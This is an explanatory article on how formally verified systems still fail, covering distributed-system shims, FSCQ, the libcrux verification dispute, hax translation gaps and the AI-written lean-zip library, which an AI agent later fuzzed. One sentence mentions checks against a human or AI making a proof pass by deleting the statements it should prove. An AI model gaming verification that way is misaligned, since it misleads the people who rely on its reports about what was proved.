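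Ten of the eleven shim bugs are probably surviving defects. Treating one socket read as a whole message is a common beginner's error in network programming, and extra commands hidden in user input are a familiar problem in web software. Chapar's corrupted data came from a standard OCaml library. If a message was too large to send, the library kept the first part in its buffer and later attached it to another message. The library's documentation didn't mention this, and the OCaml developers confirmed the problem when the researchers reported it. Any OCaml program, verified or not, could have the same bug if it sends data this way.

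Verification probably did introduce the stack overflow, because programs in Coq repeat a step by having a function call itself, where a programmer in C++ or Go would normally write a loop. However, an OCaml programmer with no interest in proofs might have written the same function. If verification was the cause, it introduced one defect that affected the running servers and five that affected only the evidence of their correctness.

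Some of the ten may instead be neglected defects. Fonseca and colleagues tested Verdi's shim by linking it to three small test programs in place of the verified code. With these and the fuzzer, their toolkit detected every shim bug except the stack overflow. Since such simple tests were enough, the developers had evidently not tested their shims this way. But all three systems were research prototypes, and researchers often leave a prototype's input and output code rough, whether or not they prove anything about the prototype. The study included no unverified prototypes for comparison, so it can't show whether verification contributed to the neglect.

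The developers confirmed all the problems the researchers reported. Verdi's developers had found and fixed two of the size bugs themselves during the study. Chapar's developers correctly pointed out that causal consistency holds if the network behaves as described in their formal model, which is the condition of their theorem. However, their shim sent updates over UDP, which does not prevent packets from being lost or duplicated, so the system as shipped did not meet that condition. The developers proposed several remedies, including dropping UDP, adding acknowledgments and limiting the size of inputs.

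### 555 bugs in unverified systems

To see where unverified distributed systems fail, Fonseca and colleagues sampled bug reports from the public trackers of LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. They used confirmed reports from March 2015 to March 2016 and left out minor bugs and those that did not affect correct functioning. The sample contained 555 bugs, 387 of them in Cassandra.

Twelve were protocol bugs, and each of the four systems had at least one. Fonseca and colleagues regard the contrast with the verified systems as evidence that verification works, but they warn against comparing the total counts because the two groups of systems are so different.

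Some of that warning also applies to the protocol bugs. Thousands of people ran Cassandra and ZooKeeper under heavy load for a year, which gave rare protocol errors many chances to appear, and nobody used the verified prototypes that heavily. However, the researchers spent months looking for protocol errors, with known Raft bugs as a guide, which ordinary users don't do. Finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems is therefore decent evidence that the proofs kept such bugs out, but a weak basis for estimating how many they prevented.

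The sample also suggests that most of the shim bugs would have existed even without verification. The unverified systems had 17 bugs in communication, 8 in recovery and 21 in logging and snapshots, the same areas in which Verdi's and Chapar's shims failed.

Protocol bugs made up about 2% of the sample. A perfect proof of the protocol would have left the other 98% in place, including 160 bugs in management tools and 230 in the code that stores data on each server. The verified prototypes had little or no code of either kind. Anyone who takes "verified distributed system" to describe a whole product would expect far too much, even if every proof is sound.

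In April 2017 a member of a system safety mailing list circulated only the part of the study's abstract about the 16 bugs. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, replied that the quotation "might be a bit misleading" by itself and added the passage about the absence of protocol bugs. He accepted that nobody can prove the entire world and that some wrong assumption will show up sooner or later. He thought the proofs were still valuable, but that engineers therefore have to look at everything outside them too.

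### FSCQ and the lost four kilobytes

Fonseca and colleagues saw good reason to verify file systems, the software that organizes data on a disk, because storage had the most bugs in their sample. *Using Crash Hoare Logic for Certifying the FSCQ File System* (Chen, Ziegler and colleagues, 2015) had already presented the first file system with a machine-checked proof that it meets a specification of what must be true after a crash.

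Crashes are difficult for file systems because most operations at first change only memory, and those changes are lost if the power fails before they reach the disk. Programs that must not lose these changes call a command such as `fdatasync`, which returns only when a file's data is safely on the disk. The original FSCQ did not support such commands. In *Verifying a high-performance crash-safe file system using a tree specification*, Chen, Chajed and colleagues added them in a faster successor, DFSCQ, specified precisely what they guarantee, and proved that the implementation meets the specification.

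Mohan, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing*, tested FSCQ with two tools they had built mainly for ordinary Linux file systems. Ace generates short sequences of file operations. CrashMonkey runs each sequence and records everything the file system writes to the disk. To simulate a power failure, it replays the recording up to the moment when a command like `fdatasync` has finished. It then restarts the file system, lets it recover and compares the saved files with a reference copy from a clean shutdown.

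This sequence made FSCQ lose data:

1. Write the first 4 kilobytes of a file.
2. Save everything to disk.
3. Write the next 4 kilobytes.
4. Call `fdatasync` on the file.
5. Crash.

After recovery, the file was 4 kilobytes long instead of 8. The second half was missing, even though a successful `fdatasync` call should have made it safe.

FSCQ's developers wrote and verified the file system in Coq, which translates it into Haskell. They added an unverified layer to connect the Haskell code to the rest of the system through C. Mohan and colleagues traced a data-loss bug to an optimization in that layer. The specification of `fdatasync` was right and the verified code presumably followed it, but the complete system still lost data that the specification required it to keep.

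The developers acknowledged the bug and patched it in October 2018. Their patch is titled "Disable logged writes for crash safety", which suggests that they switched off the faster method instead of trying to repair or verify it.

It is hard to say whether verification introduced this defect or whether it would have existed anyway. The developers needed the layer between Haskell and C only because they wrote the file system in Coq, so strictly speaking the bug is a product of verification. But optimizations also cause data loss in ordinary file systems. In 2009 the developers of ext4, a standard Linux file system, added a way to postpone some of its disk work, and many users lost files after crashes.

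The same tools found ten new bugs in two unverified Linux file systems, btrfs and F2FS, but none in ext4 or xfs. FSCQ therefore did worse in this test than the mature, unverified ext4 and xfs, even though it was tested much less. The researchers ran only 300 sequences on FSCQ, each with one main operation, but millions on btrfs and F2FS. They ran the same 300 on Yxv6, another verified file system, and reported no bugs.

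The experiment gives little information about the verified part of FSCQ. CrashMonkey's main tests simulate crashes only after a command like `fdatasync` has finished, never during an operation. Mohan and colleagues chose this limit because they assumed that a file system's basic recovery mechanism works and that the bugs are elsewhere. That mechanism is central to what FSCQ's developers proved. A longer account of the work, *CrashMonkey and ACE* (Mohan and colleagues, 2019), adds a mode that simulates crashes during an operation, but someone has to write its correctness checks by hand. The paper's only results from a verified file system are those of the 300 short sequences.

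## HACL* and libcrux: verified cryptographic libraries in use

The verified distributed systems and FSCQ were research prototypes, but Firefox and Linux include code from HACL*, a verified cryptographic library. A cryptographic library supplies other programs with encryption, digital signatures and hash functions, which reduce data to a short fingerprint. Researchers at Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University built HACL*. The company Cryspen later built libcrux, which reuses HACL* code and adds newer algorithms written in Rust. Both libraries have had bugs, and in February 2026 a public dispute began over whether any of libcrux's bugs were in verified code.

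### What the proofs cover

Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, sorts most bugs in libraries such as OpenSSL into memory errors, wrong results and side channels. A side channel lets an attacker learn a secret indirectly, for example from how long a program runs. Bhargavan helped build HACL* and co-founded Cryspen. Developers of verified libraries prove a separate property against each kind of bug:

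- Memory safety means that the code never reads or writes outside the memory it may use.
- Functional correctness means that for every input the code returns the value given by a mathematical specification. The specification can add two large numbers in one step, while the code splits them into machine words and has to carry digits from one word to the next.
- Secret independence means that a secret never decides which branch the code takes, which array element it reads, or how long an instruction such as division runs.

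Secret independence applies to the source code. Bhargavan offers no formal guarantee that it holds for the compiled program, because an optimizing compiler can reintroduce a branch on secret data.

The secret-independence check has found a bug that experts had missed. ML-KEM, formerly called Kyber, is a standard method for two parties to agree on a secret key that a quantum computer should not be able to recover. Bhargavan, Kiefer and Tamvada labeled each value in their ML-KEM code as public or secret and used a type checker to look for forbidden operations on secrets (*Verified ML-KEM (Kyber) in Rust*, 2024). The checker rejected a division. They then found the same division in the reference implementation by Kyber's designers and in several other implementations in C, Rust and Go. Dan Bernstein, a cryptographer, independently discovered the bug a few weeks later and named it KyberSlash.

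The check can miss leaks if the labels, which are part of the specification, are wrong. Bhargavan and colleagues at first labeled ciphertexts as public, but two other researchers pointed out that ML-KEM sometimes has to keep them secret while decrypting. With the wrong label, the checker would have accepted a division that could leak a secret ciphertext.

### From F* to C, and from Rust to F*

HACL*'s developers write their code in a subset of F*, a programming language with its own proof checker. A tool called KaRaMeL translates the verified code into C, and an ordinary compiler or CompCert turns the C into a program. For some algorithms the developers also verified assembly code. In the slides *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, Bhargavan says the developers generate C to save effort, because 90% of the effort in verifying C and assembly directly goes into memory safety.

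For newer algorithms, Cryspen's engineers write the program in Rust because its type system rules out most memory errors. A tool called hax then translates the program into F* solely for the proof. For customers who need C, such as the developers of Mozilla's NSS library, other tools translate the Rust code into C.

A mistake in KaRaMeL's translation may therefore make the C program wrong even though the F* source is right. A mistake in hax's translation doesn't affect the Rust program, but it means the proof is about a different program.

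### Nine years of HACL*

Bhargavan reports that 245,000 lines of verified F* code generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines, about 1.3% of the combined C and assembly, are unverified C stubs that come with KaRaMeL and handle platform-specific details.

Between 2017 and 2026 the developers twice found bugs in the specifications. More commonly, users found bugs in the stubs. These appeared when someone tried the library on a platform the project did not test, and they often involved endianness, the order in which a processor stores the bytes of a number.

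If bugs were spread evenly over the code, about one in 76 would be in the stubs. By Bhargavan's account, the stubs contained more bugs than the rest of the library combined. Fonseca and colleagues found the same concentration in the shims of distributed systems, but those systems were prototypes that few people used. Firefox and Linux developers have reviewed and tested HACL*'s generated code for years, so its good record is harder to attribute to too little searching for bugs.

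However, this account comes from the developer, and it neither gives a total number of bugs nor compares HACL* with an unverified library. Most of the stub bugs are likely to be surviving defects, because any portable C library needs code for handling different platforms, and that code would probably cause trouble in an unverified library too.

Bhargavan says that the team had to change the code as well as the proofs to fix the two specification bugs, so the code had presumably followed the mistaken specification. Verification may not have caused the mistakes, since a programmer could have misread the standard in the same way without writing a proof.

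### Thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, a companion library for encrypting messages to a recipient's public key. Nine were in unverified code and four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi works at the consultancy Symbolic Software, which published many of the findings in a series of posts starting with *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026). The current versions of these posts name "CE Labs" in their criticism because Cryspen moved its cryptographic engineering to a spin-off of that name in June, according to the company's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026).

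The table lists some of the defects in unverified code, taken from the paper and the first post.

| Library | Defect | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| libcrux | Versions for different processors disagreed about byte order | Decryption failures in Signal |
| libcrux | Replacement for a missing processor instruction used wrong arguments | Wrong keys and signatures |
| hpke-rs | Message counter was too small | Encryption could become breakable after 4.3 billion messages |
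| hpke-rs | No check for a shared secret of zero | Attacker could force a predictable key |
| libcrux-psq | Wrapper crashed instead of reporting a decryption error | One malformed message could stop the program |
| libcrux | Key generation fixed five random bits too early | 251 random bits instead of 256, with no practical harm |

The message counter bug was the most serious of these by severity rating. Encryption of this kind needs a nonce, a number that the sender must never use twice with the same key. The library derived each nonce from a 32-bit counter. After 2³² messages, about 4.3 billion, the counter went back to zero and the nonces repeated, which can reveal message contents or let an attacker forge messages. The overflow check could not catch this because it compared the counter with a limit that no 32-bit number can reach. Rust would have stopped the program at the overflow in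 a debug build, but in a release build it silently lets the number wrap around. OSV's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) rates the bug 9.3 out of 10, although a sender at 1,000 messages per second would need about 50 days in one session to trigger it.

These look like surviving defects, because programmers who have never written a proof also forget checks and choose counters that are too small. In libcrux-psq, the verified decryption code correctly returned an error, but the unverified wrapper around it turned the error into a crash. The correct error handling was commented out on the next line of the source file.

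Symbolic Software interprets the bugs as signs that the developers neglected ordinary engineering in favor of the verifiable core. That is possible, since published standards explicitly required some of the missing checks and a careful reviewer could have noticed the omissions. But libcrux is also a young library from a small company, with version numbers still below 0.1, and Kobeissi's study does not compare it with an unverified library of similar age and size.

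### The byte-order bug in Signal

The messaging app Signal keeps changing its encryption keys during a conversation, so that an attacker who steals one key can't read everything. This mechanism is called a ratchet, and its post-quantum part uses libcrux's ML-KEM. According to Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, the design needed to run ML-KEM in separate steps, and Cryspen wrote a new interface for this at Signal's request.

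Libcrux has several backends, which are versions of the same code for different kinds of processor. Kobeissi reports that an endianness bug across backends caused real decryption failures in the ratchet. Suppose one backend writes the number 1 as the bytes 01 00, with the low-order byte first. A backend that reads the high-order byte first would read them as 256. Every later calculation would then use the wrong number, so the two parties could end up with different keys and the recipient couldn't decrypt the message.

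The mismatch may have been in data that libcrux saves between the steps. The ML-KEM standard fixes the byte format of keys and ciphertexts, but each library's developers choose the format of its intermediate results. In a copy of Signal's code published on docs.rs as *spqr-syft 0.85.3-beta.5*, the sender saves 2,080 bytes after the first step and reads them back for the second.

The same file shows how a proof and a test can both miss such a bug. Its formal contracts for these steps specify only the lengths of the results, such as 2,080 bytes for the saved state and 32 bytes for the secret, so they can hold even when the bytes are in the wrong order. The file also has a test that runs all the steps and compares the two parties' secrets, but it runs on a single machine, where one backend would normally do both the writing and the reading.

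libcrux had another platform bug that is easy to confuse with this one. Some ARM processors have an instruction that speeds up SHA-3, a family of hash functions that ML-KEM uses. For processors without the instruction, libcrux had an unverified fallback. In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, reported that the same starting value produced different keys on an Ampere server and on an Apple computer. The fallback passed incorrect arguments, and according to GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025), this corrupted the hashes and led to wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures. Version 0.0.4 fixed it. Bhargavan acknowledged that he had introduced the bug and had tested only on newer ARM machines, which never run the fallback.

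*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that an AI system wrote the internal specifications and proofs for a production library in 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $467. Platform-specific code also limits these newer proofs, which cover the portable backend but not the faster ones that use special processor instructions.

### The wrong rounding constant

On February 12, 2026, Bhargavan wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux and invited people to look for some. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, published the same day, described three bugs. Two were in the formal specification of ML-KEM, and one was in a lemma, an intermediate statement used in a larger proof.

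ML-KEM makes its messages shorter by compressing numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits, and the receiver expands them again. To expand x, the standard multiplies it by 3329/2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this with whole numbers only, by adding half the divisor before it divides and then rounding down:

(3329 × x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down

Libcrux's specification added 1664 instead of 2^(d−1). Half of 3329, rounded down, is 1664, which is the right constant for compression, where the divisor is 3329. Someone had apparently copied it from the compression formula just above.

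When d = 4 and x = 1, the divisor is 16, so the right constant is 8. The standard gives (3329 + 8) / 16 = 208.6, which rounds down to 208. The specification gives (3329 + 1664) / 16 = 312.1, which rounds down to 312. Libcrux's Rust code used the right constant and returned 208.

Symbolic Software writes that the specification and the standard disagree on every input for all the values of d that ML-KEM uses. This is true for d = 1, 4, 5 and 10, but not for d = 11. In that case the divisor is 2,048 and the two constants differ by only 640, so the specification gives the wrong result for 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs and the right one for the other 1,408, including 0 and 1.

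The other specification error was in encryption. ML-KEM converts polynomials to a representation in which it can multiply them quickly, then converts them back. The specification omitted one conversion back, so it added numbers in one representation to numbers in the other. The Rust code included the conversion, and an English comment above it described the calculation correctly, but the function's formal annotation repeated the specification's mistake.

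### The lemma that nobody checked

The third error was in a lemma about a function that unpacks 12-bit numbers from a string of bytes. The results can range from 0 to 4,095, but the lemma stated that each one fits into a single bit, meaning it is 0 or 1. The lemma for 1-bit numbers in the same file has the same bound, so this too looks like a copying mistake.

A proof checker should have rejected the false lemma at once, but the checker never examined it. F* can admit a proof, which means that it accepts the statement without checking the argument for it. Developers do this so that they can work on one part of a proof while another is unfinished or slow to check. In libcrux, three things combined to keep the lemma unchecked:

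1. The build had a list of slow modules, which it admitted by default. The module with the lemma was on the list.
2. The procedure that was meant to prove the lemma accepted every statement when F* ran in this mode.
3. A setting could turn on full checking of the slow modules, but Symbolic Software found no script or automatic test in the repository that used it.

The project's status document nevertheless listed the module as verified for correctness, while a comment at the top of the source file gave its status as "Lax". The change that added the lemma was titled "remove admit", so the developer was trying to improve the proof.

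Admitted proofs also hid the two specification errors. The proof that the Rust encryption code matched the specification was in an admitted module, so the prover never checked the correct code against the wrong formula. IronFleet's build tool had a similar effect when it treated a prover crash as success, but that was an accident, whereas libcrux's developers had configured their build to skip these proofs.

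The code returns 208 where the specification requires 312, so a proof that they agree must fail. Somebody would then have had to find out why, and would probably have corrected the specification. Symbolic Software argues that even completed proofs would only have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition, but correct code can't be proved to match a wrong definition. The redundancy argument for verification applies here, but it depends on running the checker.

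Other teams have found bugs because a proof failed. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a Rust routine that outputs a SHA-3 hash in pieces. The proof failed on the case where one call stopped partway through an 8-byte block, because the next call could overwrite bytes that had just been written. The bug did not affect programs that read the whole output in one call, but ML-KEM reads it in several. Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) reports that Apple's verification work also exposed a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature standard, before Apple deployed it.

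Kobeissi's remaining specification error, a wrong definition of multiplication in libcrux's version of ML-DSA, might have gone undetected even in a full check. It makes the proofs for one Intel backend unsound because they depend on axioms, which the checker accepts without proof. Only a reader or a test can find a false axiom, unless it contradicts something else in the proof.

### What each side's claim amounts to

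The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Bhargavan's statement is true if "verified code" means running code with a checked proof. Kobeissi found no such code that returned a wrong result, and in all three cases from February 12 the Rust program was correct. But the statement is much weaker than it sounds, because the documentation also called modules "verified" when the build skipped their proofs. If those modules contain no bugs, their programmers and testers deserve the credit, because the skipped proofs had not yet ruled any out.

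Kobeissi's claim to have found bugs in verified code is true of the specifications and the lemma. All four errors are introduced defects and, as far as anyone has shown, also evidence defects. They are a good reason to distrust the "verified" label on those modules, but they are weak evidence that checked proofs fail, because three of the four were never put through the checker.

The hardest point for Cryspen to answer is that its stated process is inconsistent with the build settings Symbolic Software describes. Bhargavan wrote that developers must reverify all the code before merging a change, but those settings skip slow modules, and no automatic run includes them. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that strongly favors Kobeissi, puts the share of ML-KEM code with checked proofs at 58.4%. If that figure is right, the library had substantial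 verification, but far less than a reader of the status document would have assumed.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. Cryspen sold verified cryptography, and the article that announced its ML-KEM code ends with an invitation to ask about its services. Symbolic Software sells security audits and formal verification. In May 2026 it also released hpke-ng, a direct competitor to hpke-rs, and cited the hpke-rs bugs as a reason for writing it (Symbolic Software, 2026). These interests are a reason for caution about the word "theatre" on one side and phrases like "the highest level of assurance" on the other, but they don't affect the arithmetic of the rounding constant, which anyone can check by hand.

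Symbolic Software confirms that the counter and the missing check for a zero secret have since been fixed, and RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) lists version 0.6.0 of hpke-rs as the first with a corrected counter. Credit is also disputed. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen closed its proposed fixes, blocked its account and then merged the same changes under the chief executive's name. The hpke-rs security advisory, in the copy published by Endor Labs, does credit Kobeissi as the first to report two of the problems.

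Cryspen also began rewriting its documentation in February to state more exactly what it had proved. According to flyingpenguin, Bhargavan told the news site The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". The blog also reports that a maintainer of RustSec, a public database of Rust security advisories, merged the advisories within the hour, and that the same maintainer had blocked Kobeissi and closed his submissions. Bhargavan's remark and the advisories concern disclosure, not the specifications or the lemma. Symbolic Software proposed a one-line correction for each of these.

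### Amazon's verified library

Kobeissi also examined the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure at the verification boundary. Amazon's proofs work differently. *Crux, a Precise Verifier for Rust and Other Languages* (2024) explains that Amazon and the company Galois used a tool called SAW. SAW runs a program on symbols instead of particular numbers to get a formula for the output, then checks that this formula equals the one in the specification. This method works well for cryptography because most of the code performs a fixed, limited number of steps. It also let the team verify existing C and assembly code without changing it.

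Since two different methods led to the same types of failure, the boundary problem is unlikely to be peculiar to F* or Cryspen. Kobeissi finds that the projects differ in how systematically they document what is outside the proof, whether they run the proofs automatically after each change, and how clearly they tell users what the proofs cover. Of these practices, running the proofs automatically would have made the most difference to the errors in libcrux. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* goes further and includes automatic checks that no human or AI has made a proof pass by removing the statements it was supposed to prove.

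### The gaps in hax

In April 2026 Kobeissi turned from the library to hax, the tool that translates its Rust code into F*. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines whether the F* model behaves like the original Rust program. If it does not, even a complete, checked proof may establish little about the program that runs. Hax rewrites the program in 35 phases, each removing a feature of Rust, and nobody has proved that these phases preserve the program's meaning.

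Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* describes five small programs that demonstrate gaps:

| Program | What hax or its F* library does | What a proof can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA signing | Gives some `while` loops an unusable termination measure | Whether the loop rejects unsafe signatures |
| ML-KEM arithmetic | Treats integer overflow as a crash | Wrong results in release builds, where numbers wrap around |
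| Ed25519 key preparation | Turns a programmer's `assume!` into an axiom | Anything, if the assumption is false |
| ML-KEM sampling | Represents some loops by an operation with no definition | Whether the sampled numbers are in range |
| ChaCha20 encryption | Declares bit rotation without saying what it does | Whether the code rotates by the right amount |

The Ed25519 program, the simplest, sets a bit that it should clear, and the next line makes hax assume that the bit is clear. The F* model then contains a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so F* accepts whatever the programmer claims about the rest of the function.

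F* fully accepted three of the five programs, those for arithmetic, key preparation and encryption, but rejected the two with `while` loops. Symbolic Software attributes the rejections to an unrelated limitation of F* and adds that projects usually admit modules with such loops. But by its own description, the signing loop's termination measure requires F* to prove that 0 is less than 0, so a full check should reject that loop anyway. The loop problem is therefore most dangerous when a project admits the module instead of fully checking it.

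Kobeissi wrote all five programs as demonstrations, and none is a bug found in a released library. The Ed25519 example requires a programmer to state something false using `assume!`, which Symbolic Software itself classifies as a feature. The ChaCha20 program is correct, but the complaint is that F* would also have accepted a version that rotates by 15 bits instead of 16. The standard test values would catch that error immediately.

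Real code nevertheless uses these mechanisms. The copy of Signal's ratchet code contains two `assume!` lines, which state that the first encryption step succeeded and that its results have the expected sizes. Both assumptions look reasonable, but the proof does not check them. The same difference between debug and release builds let the counter in hpke-rs wrap around unnoticed.

Symbolic Software says hax produces real proofs in the cases it handles well, such as loops with a fixed number of steps and arithmetic with explicit limits. In those cases, F* rejected code that violated its stated result. The company told hax's maintainers about the problems before publication and said the loop default could be fixed by changing one line. Bhargavan had already acknowledged the general risk in February, though not these particular gaps. He wrote that users need to trust hax, F* and the Rust compiler,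 and that his team has to review and test all three.

One way to remove the translation from the trusted computing base is to prove properties of the compiled program. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind did this for security properties of Signal's main library, with about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof. The result still depends on trusting about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proof also represents the low-level cryptographic components by contracts and assumptions. A byte-order mistake inside ML-KEM would probably violate one of those assumptions, and the proof would not detect it.

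## lean-zip: a program written and proved by AI agents, then fuzzed

The Signal proofs covered code written by people, whereas AI wrote both the program and the proof for lean-zip, a compression library from early 2026. Kim Morrison works at the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. She asked Claude, a general-purpose AI model from Anthropic, to convert the widely used C library zlib to Lean. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, announced the result in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). He said in The Peterman Post's interview *Creator of Lean* that the work took about a week and that six months earlier he would have thought it impossible.

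Claude first wrote a readable Lean version of zlib, which passed the original library's test suite. It then proved theorems about this version, including the main one, which Morrison had requested in her prompt. When de Moura wrote his announcement in February, work had begun on a faster version, with a proof that it behaves the same as the readable one. According to the blog kirancodes, ten agents built lean-zip, but de Moura's slides *Lean* (2026) give that number for a different project, Radix.

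### The round-trip theorem

The main theorem is that if lean-zip compresses data into the zlib format and then decompresses the result, it returns the original data without an error. The theorem covers every compression level and any sequence of bytes shorter than 1 gigabyte (1,073,741,824 bytes).

The size limit comes from the way Claude wrote the proof. Lean normally requires proof that a function will stop, and a simple way to guarantee this is to give the function a fixed number of steps, called fuel. The proof then has to show that the fuel never runs out, and Claude chose enough for inputs below 1 gigabyte. De Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed the limit. He also reports round-trip theorems for gzip and for DEFLATE, the compression method that the zlib and gzip formats are thin wrappers around. As Wuffs' *Deflate* explains, DEFLATE combines Huffman codes, which give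 common symbols shorter bit patterns, with references back to earlier data.

As a specification, the theorem is weak. This program satisfies it too:

```
def compress(data, level):
    return data

def decompress(data):
    return data
```

The program never makes anything smaller, and no other zlib program could read its output. A more realistic mistake could also go undetected. If the compressor and decompressor both counted back-references from 0 where the standard counts from 1, the decompressor would read the compressor's output correctly but misread files made by other programs. The single-machine test in Signal's ratchet code had the same weakness.

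The theorem also covers the decompressor only on data that lean-zip itself compressed. Most files a decompressor reads come from other programs, and some are damaged or malicious.

Ruling out the copying program requires a formal description of DEFLATE and a theorem that the decompressor follows it. Senjak (2018) wrote such a description in Coq but could only test it, not prove it correct, using the Canterbury Corpus, a collection of files for comparing compression programs. The standard's English text also leaves some cases unspecified. *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* describes those a programmer found when writing a decompressor from the standard alone. A formal description has to settle each of these cases.

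De Moura's announcement names only the three round-trip theorems. According to kirancodes, there are also proofs about Huffman codes and CRC32, a checksum. The README of kim-em's *lean-zstd*, a project that Morrison split off from lean-zip for the newer Zstandard format, mentions a folder of formal specifications. Theorems of this kind can show that parts of a program follow a standard. But the evidence the announcement offers that lean-zip as a whole agrees with zlib is the test suite. De Moura writes that passing it confirmed "behavioral equivalence", which is too strong because, as he argues in the same article, testing provides confidence and only proof provides a guarantee.

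### 105 million executions

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan, who writes kirancodes, had a Claude agent look for bugs in lean-zip. Gopinathan first deleted the theorems, specifications and documentation, because an agent that knew the code was verified might give up too early.

Gopinathan also removed lean-zip's connection to the original C library so that the tests would run the Lean code. The project's README as of March 2026, kim-em's *lean-zip*, describes the package as "Lean 4 bindings for zlib and Zstandard compression", and its examples call functions with different names from those in the theorem. Users who follow the README would apparently run the C code instead, which lean-zip's proofs do not cover.

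The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including the decompressors, the compressor and the code that unpacks ZIP and tar archives. It started them from 359 sample files and wrote 48 files by hand, modeled on known vulnerabilities in zlib. The fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times. The agent also used AddressSanitizer and Valgrind, tools that report when a program accesses memory it should not.

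The agent found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime and a way to crash lean-zip's archive parser, which reads ZIP headers and extracts files. It found no memory error in the Lean application code.

The clean result is probably due more to the Lean language than to the round-trip theorem. A C program that reads past the end of an array may continue with whatever data is there. Lean can check the position while the program runs, or the programmer can prove in advance that it is valid. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) gives an example from a Zstandard decompressor, in which one kind of block always contains exactly one byte. A short proof of that fact lets the program read the byte without a check. A Lean library with no round-trip theorem might therefore have done about as well in this test.

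The tools also checked for crashes and memory errors, not wrong answers, so they would not have detected lean-zip silently returning the wrong bytes for a file from another program. The experiment is therefore good evidence of memory safety, at least for inputs like those the fuzzers tried, but it hardly tests whether lean-zip follows the DEFLATE standard.

### How 24 + n became 23

Lean's runtime puts a 24-byte header in front of every byte array, so for an array of n bytes it requests 24 + n bytes of memory. The processor keeps the sum in 64 bits, which can hold numbers up to 2⁶⁴ − 1. A larger sum wraps around, like the message counter in hpke-rs. For the largest possible n:

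24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23

The runtime then requests 23 bytes of memory, less than the header alone needs, and reads up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into the space after the header. Gopinathan's five-line demonstration reads a file containing only the word "hello", and the runtime writes even those five letters outside the requested memory.

An attacker could trigger this in lean-zip with a 156-byte ZIP file. A ZIP file records the compressed size of each file inside it. The archive parser passed that number to the runtime without comparing it with the actual size of the ZIP file. The same missing check caused the parser crash, as the table shows.

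| Size stated in the ZIP file | Memory requested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bytes | 124 bytes | Normal |
| 2⁶² bytes (4.6 exabytes) | 2⁶² + 24 bytes | Out of memory, program stops |
| 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes | 23 bytes | Buffer overflow |

The standard program unzip checks the stated size first and handles such files without crashing. No theorems covered lean-zip's archive parser. One comparison there would have stopped both attacks on lean-zip, but it would not have protected other programs. Every Lean program that creates a byte array relies on the same runtime function, and the fault was in every version of Lean 4 up to at least April 11, 2026. A program is vulnerable only if an outsider can make it request an enormous array, so one that always reads 64 kilobytes at a time is safe. Developers cannot rule out the fault by proving a theorem about their own Lean program, because the runtime is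 part of the trusted computing base.

The missing size check is most likely a surviving defect, since it is an ordinary mistake in code that reads untrusted files. The runtime overflow is harder to classify, for the same reason as the bug in FSCQ's layer between Haskell and C. The original zlib doesn't use Lean's runtime, so strictly speaking, choosing a language with proofs brought this defect into the library. But the runtime function is ordinary C++ code, and forgetting that a sum can overflow is a common error in C and C++, including in programs that nobody has tried to verify.

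Lean also makes one of lean-zip's documented weaknesses harder to fix. While lean-zip extracts an archive, another user on the same computer could replace a new folder with a link to another location, and lean-zip would write its files there. According to the README, the fix requires operating-system functions that Lean's standard library lacks.

### Did the proof fail?

Gopinathan titled the post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Some readers objected that the title suggests an invalid proof, although both bugs were in code that the proof did not cover. One compared the title to blaming a test suite for a bug in a file it never tests. Others replied that people run the whole program, and that a user whose computer crashes does not care which layer caused the crash.

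The objection is right about the proof, because every theorem about lean-zip would still hold unchanged after repairs to the runtime and the parser. But the title also responds to a broad claim, since de Moura's slides say that the AI "proved the code correct" without mentioning the archive parser. Gopinathan's post is also inconsistent on this point. It first describes the stripped-down library as purely verified code, so that any bug in it would be an error in verified code, but later explains that no theorem ever covered the archive parser.

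The post's conclusion is more favorable to verification than its title. Gopinathan calls the absence of memory errors in the application code the remarkable result, and compares it with Csmith's failure to find bugs in CompCert's verified passes. In Gopinathan's view, the two bugs show that verification depends on which questions developers think to ask and which foundations they choose to trust.

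### The cost of proving more

Morrison could extend the proofs to the archive parser, for example by proving that it never requests more memory than the size of the ZIP file justifies. Cost used to be the main obstacle to such work, but ImperialViolet reports that several AI models can now prove strong theorems in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription.

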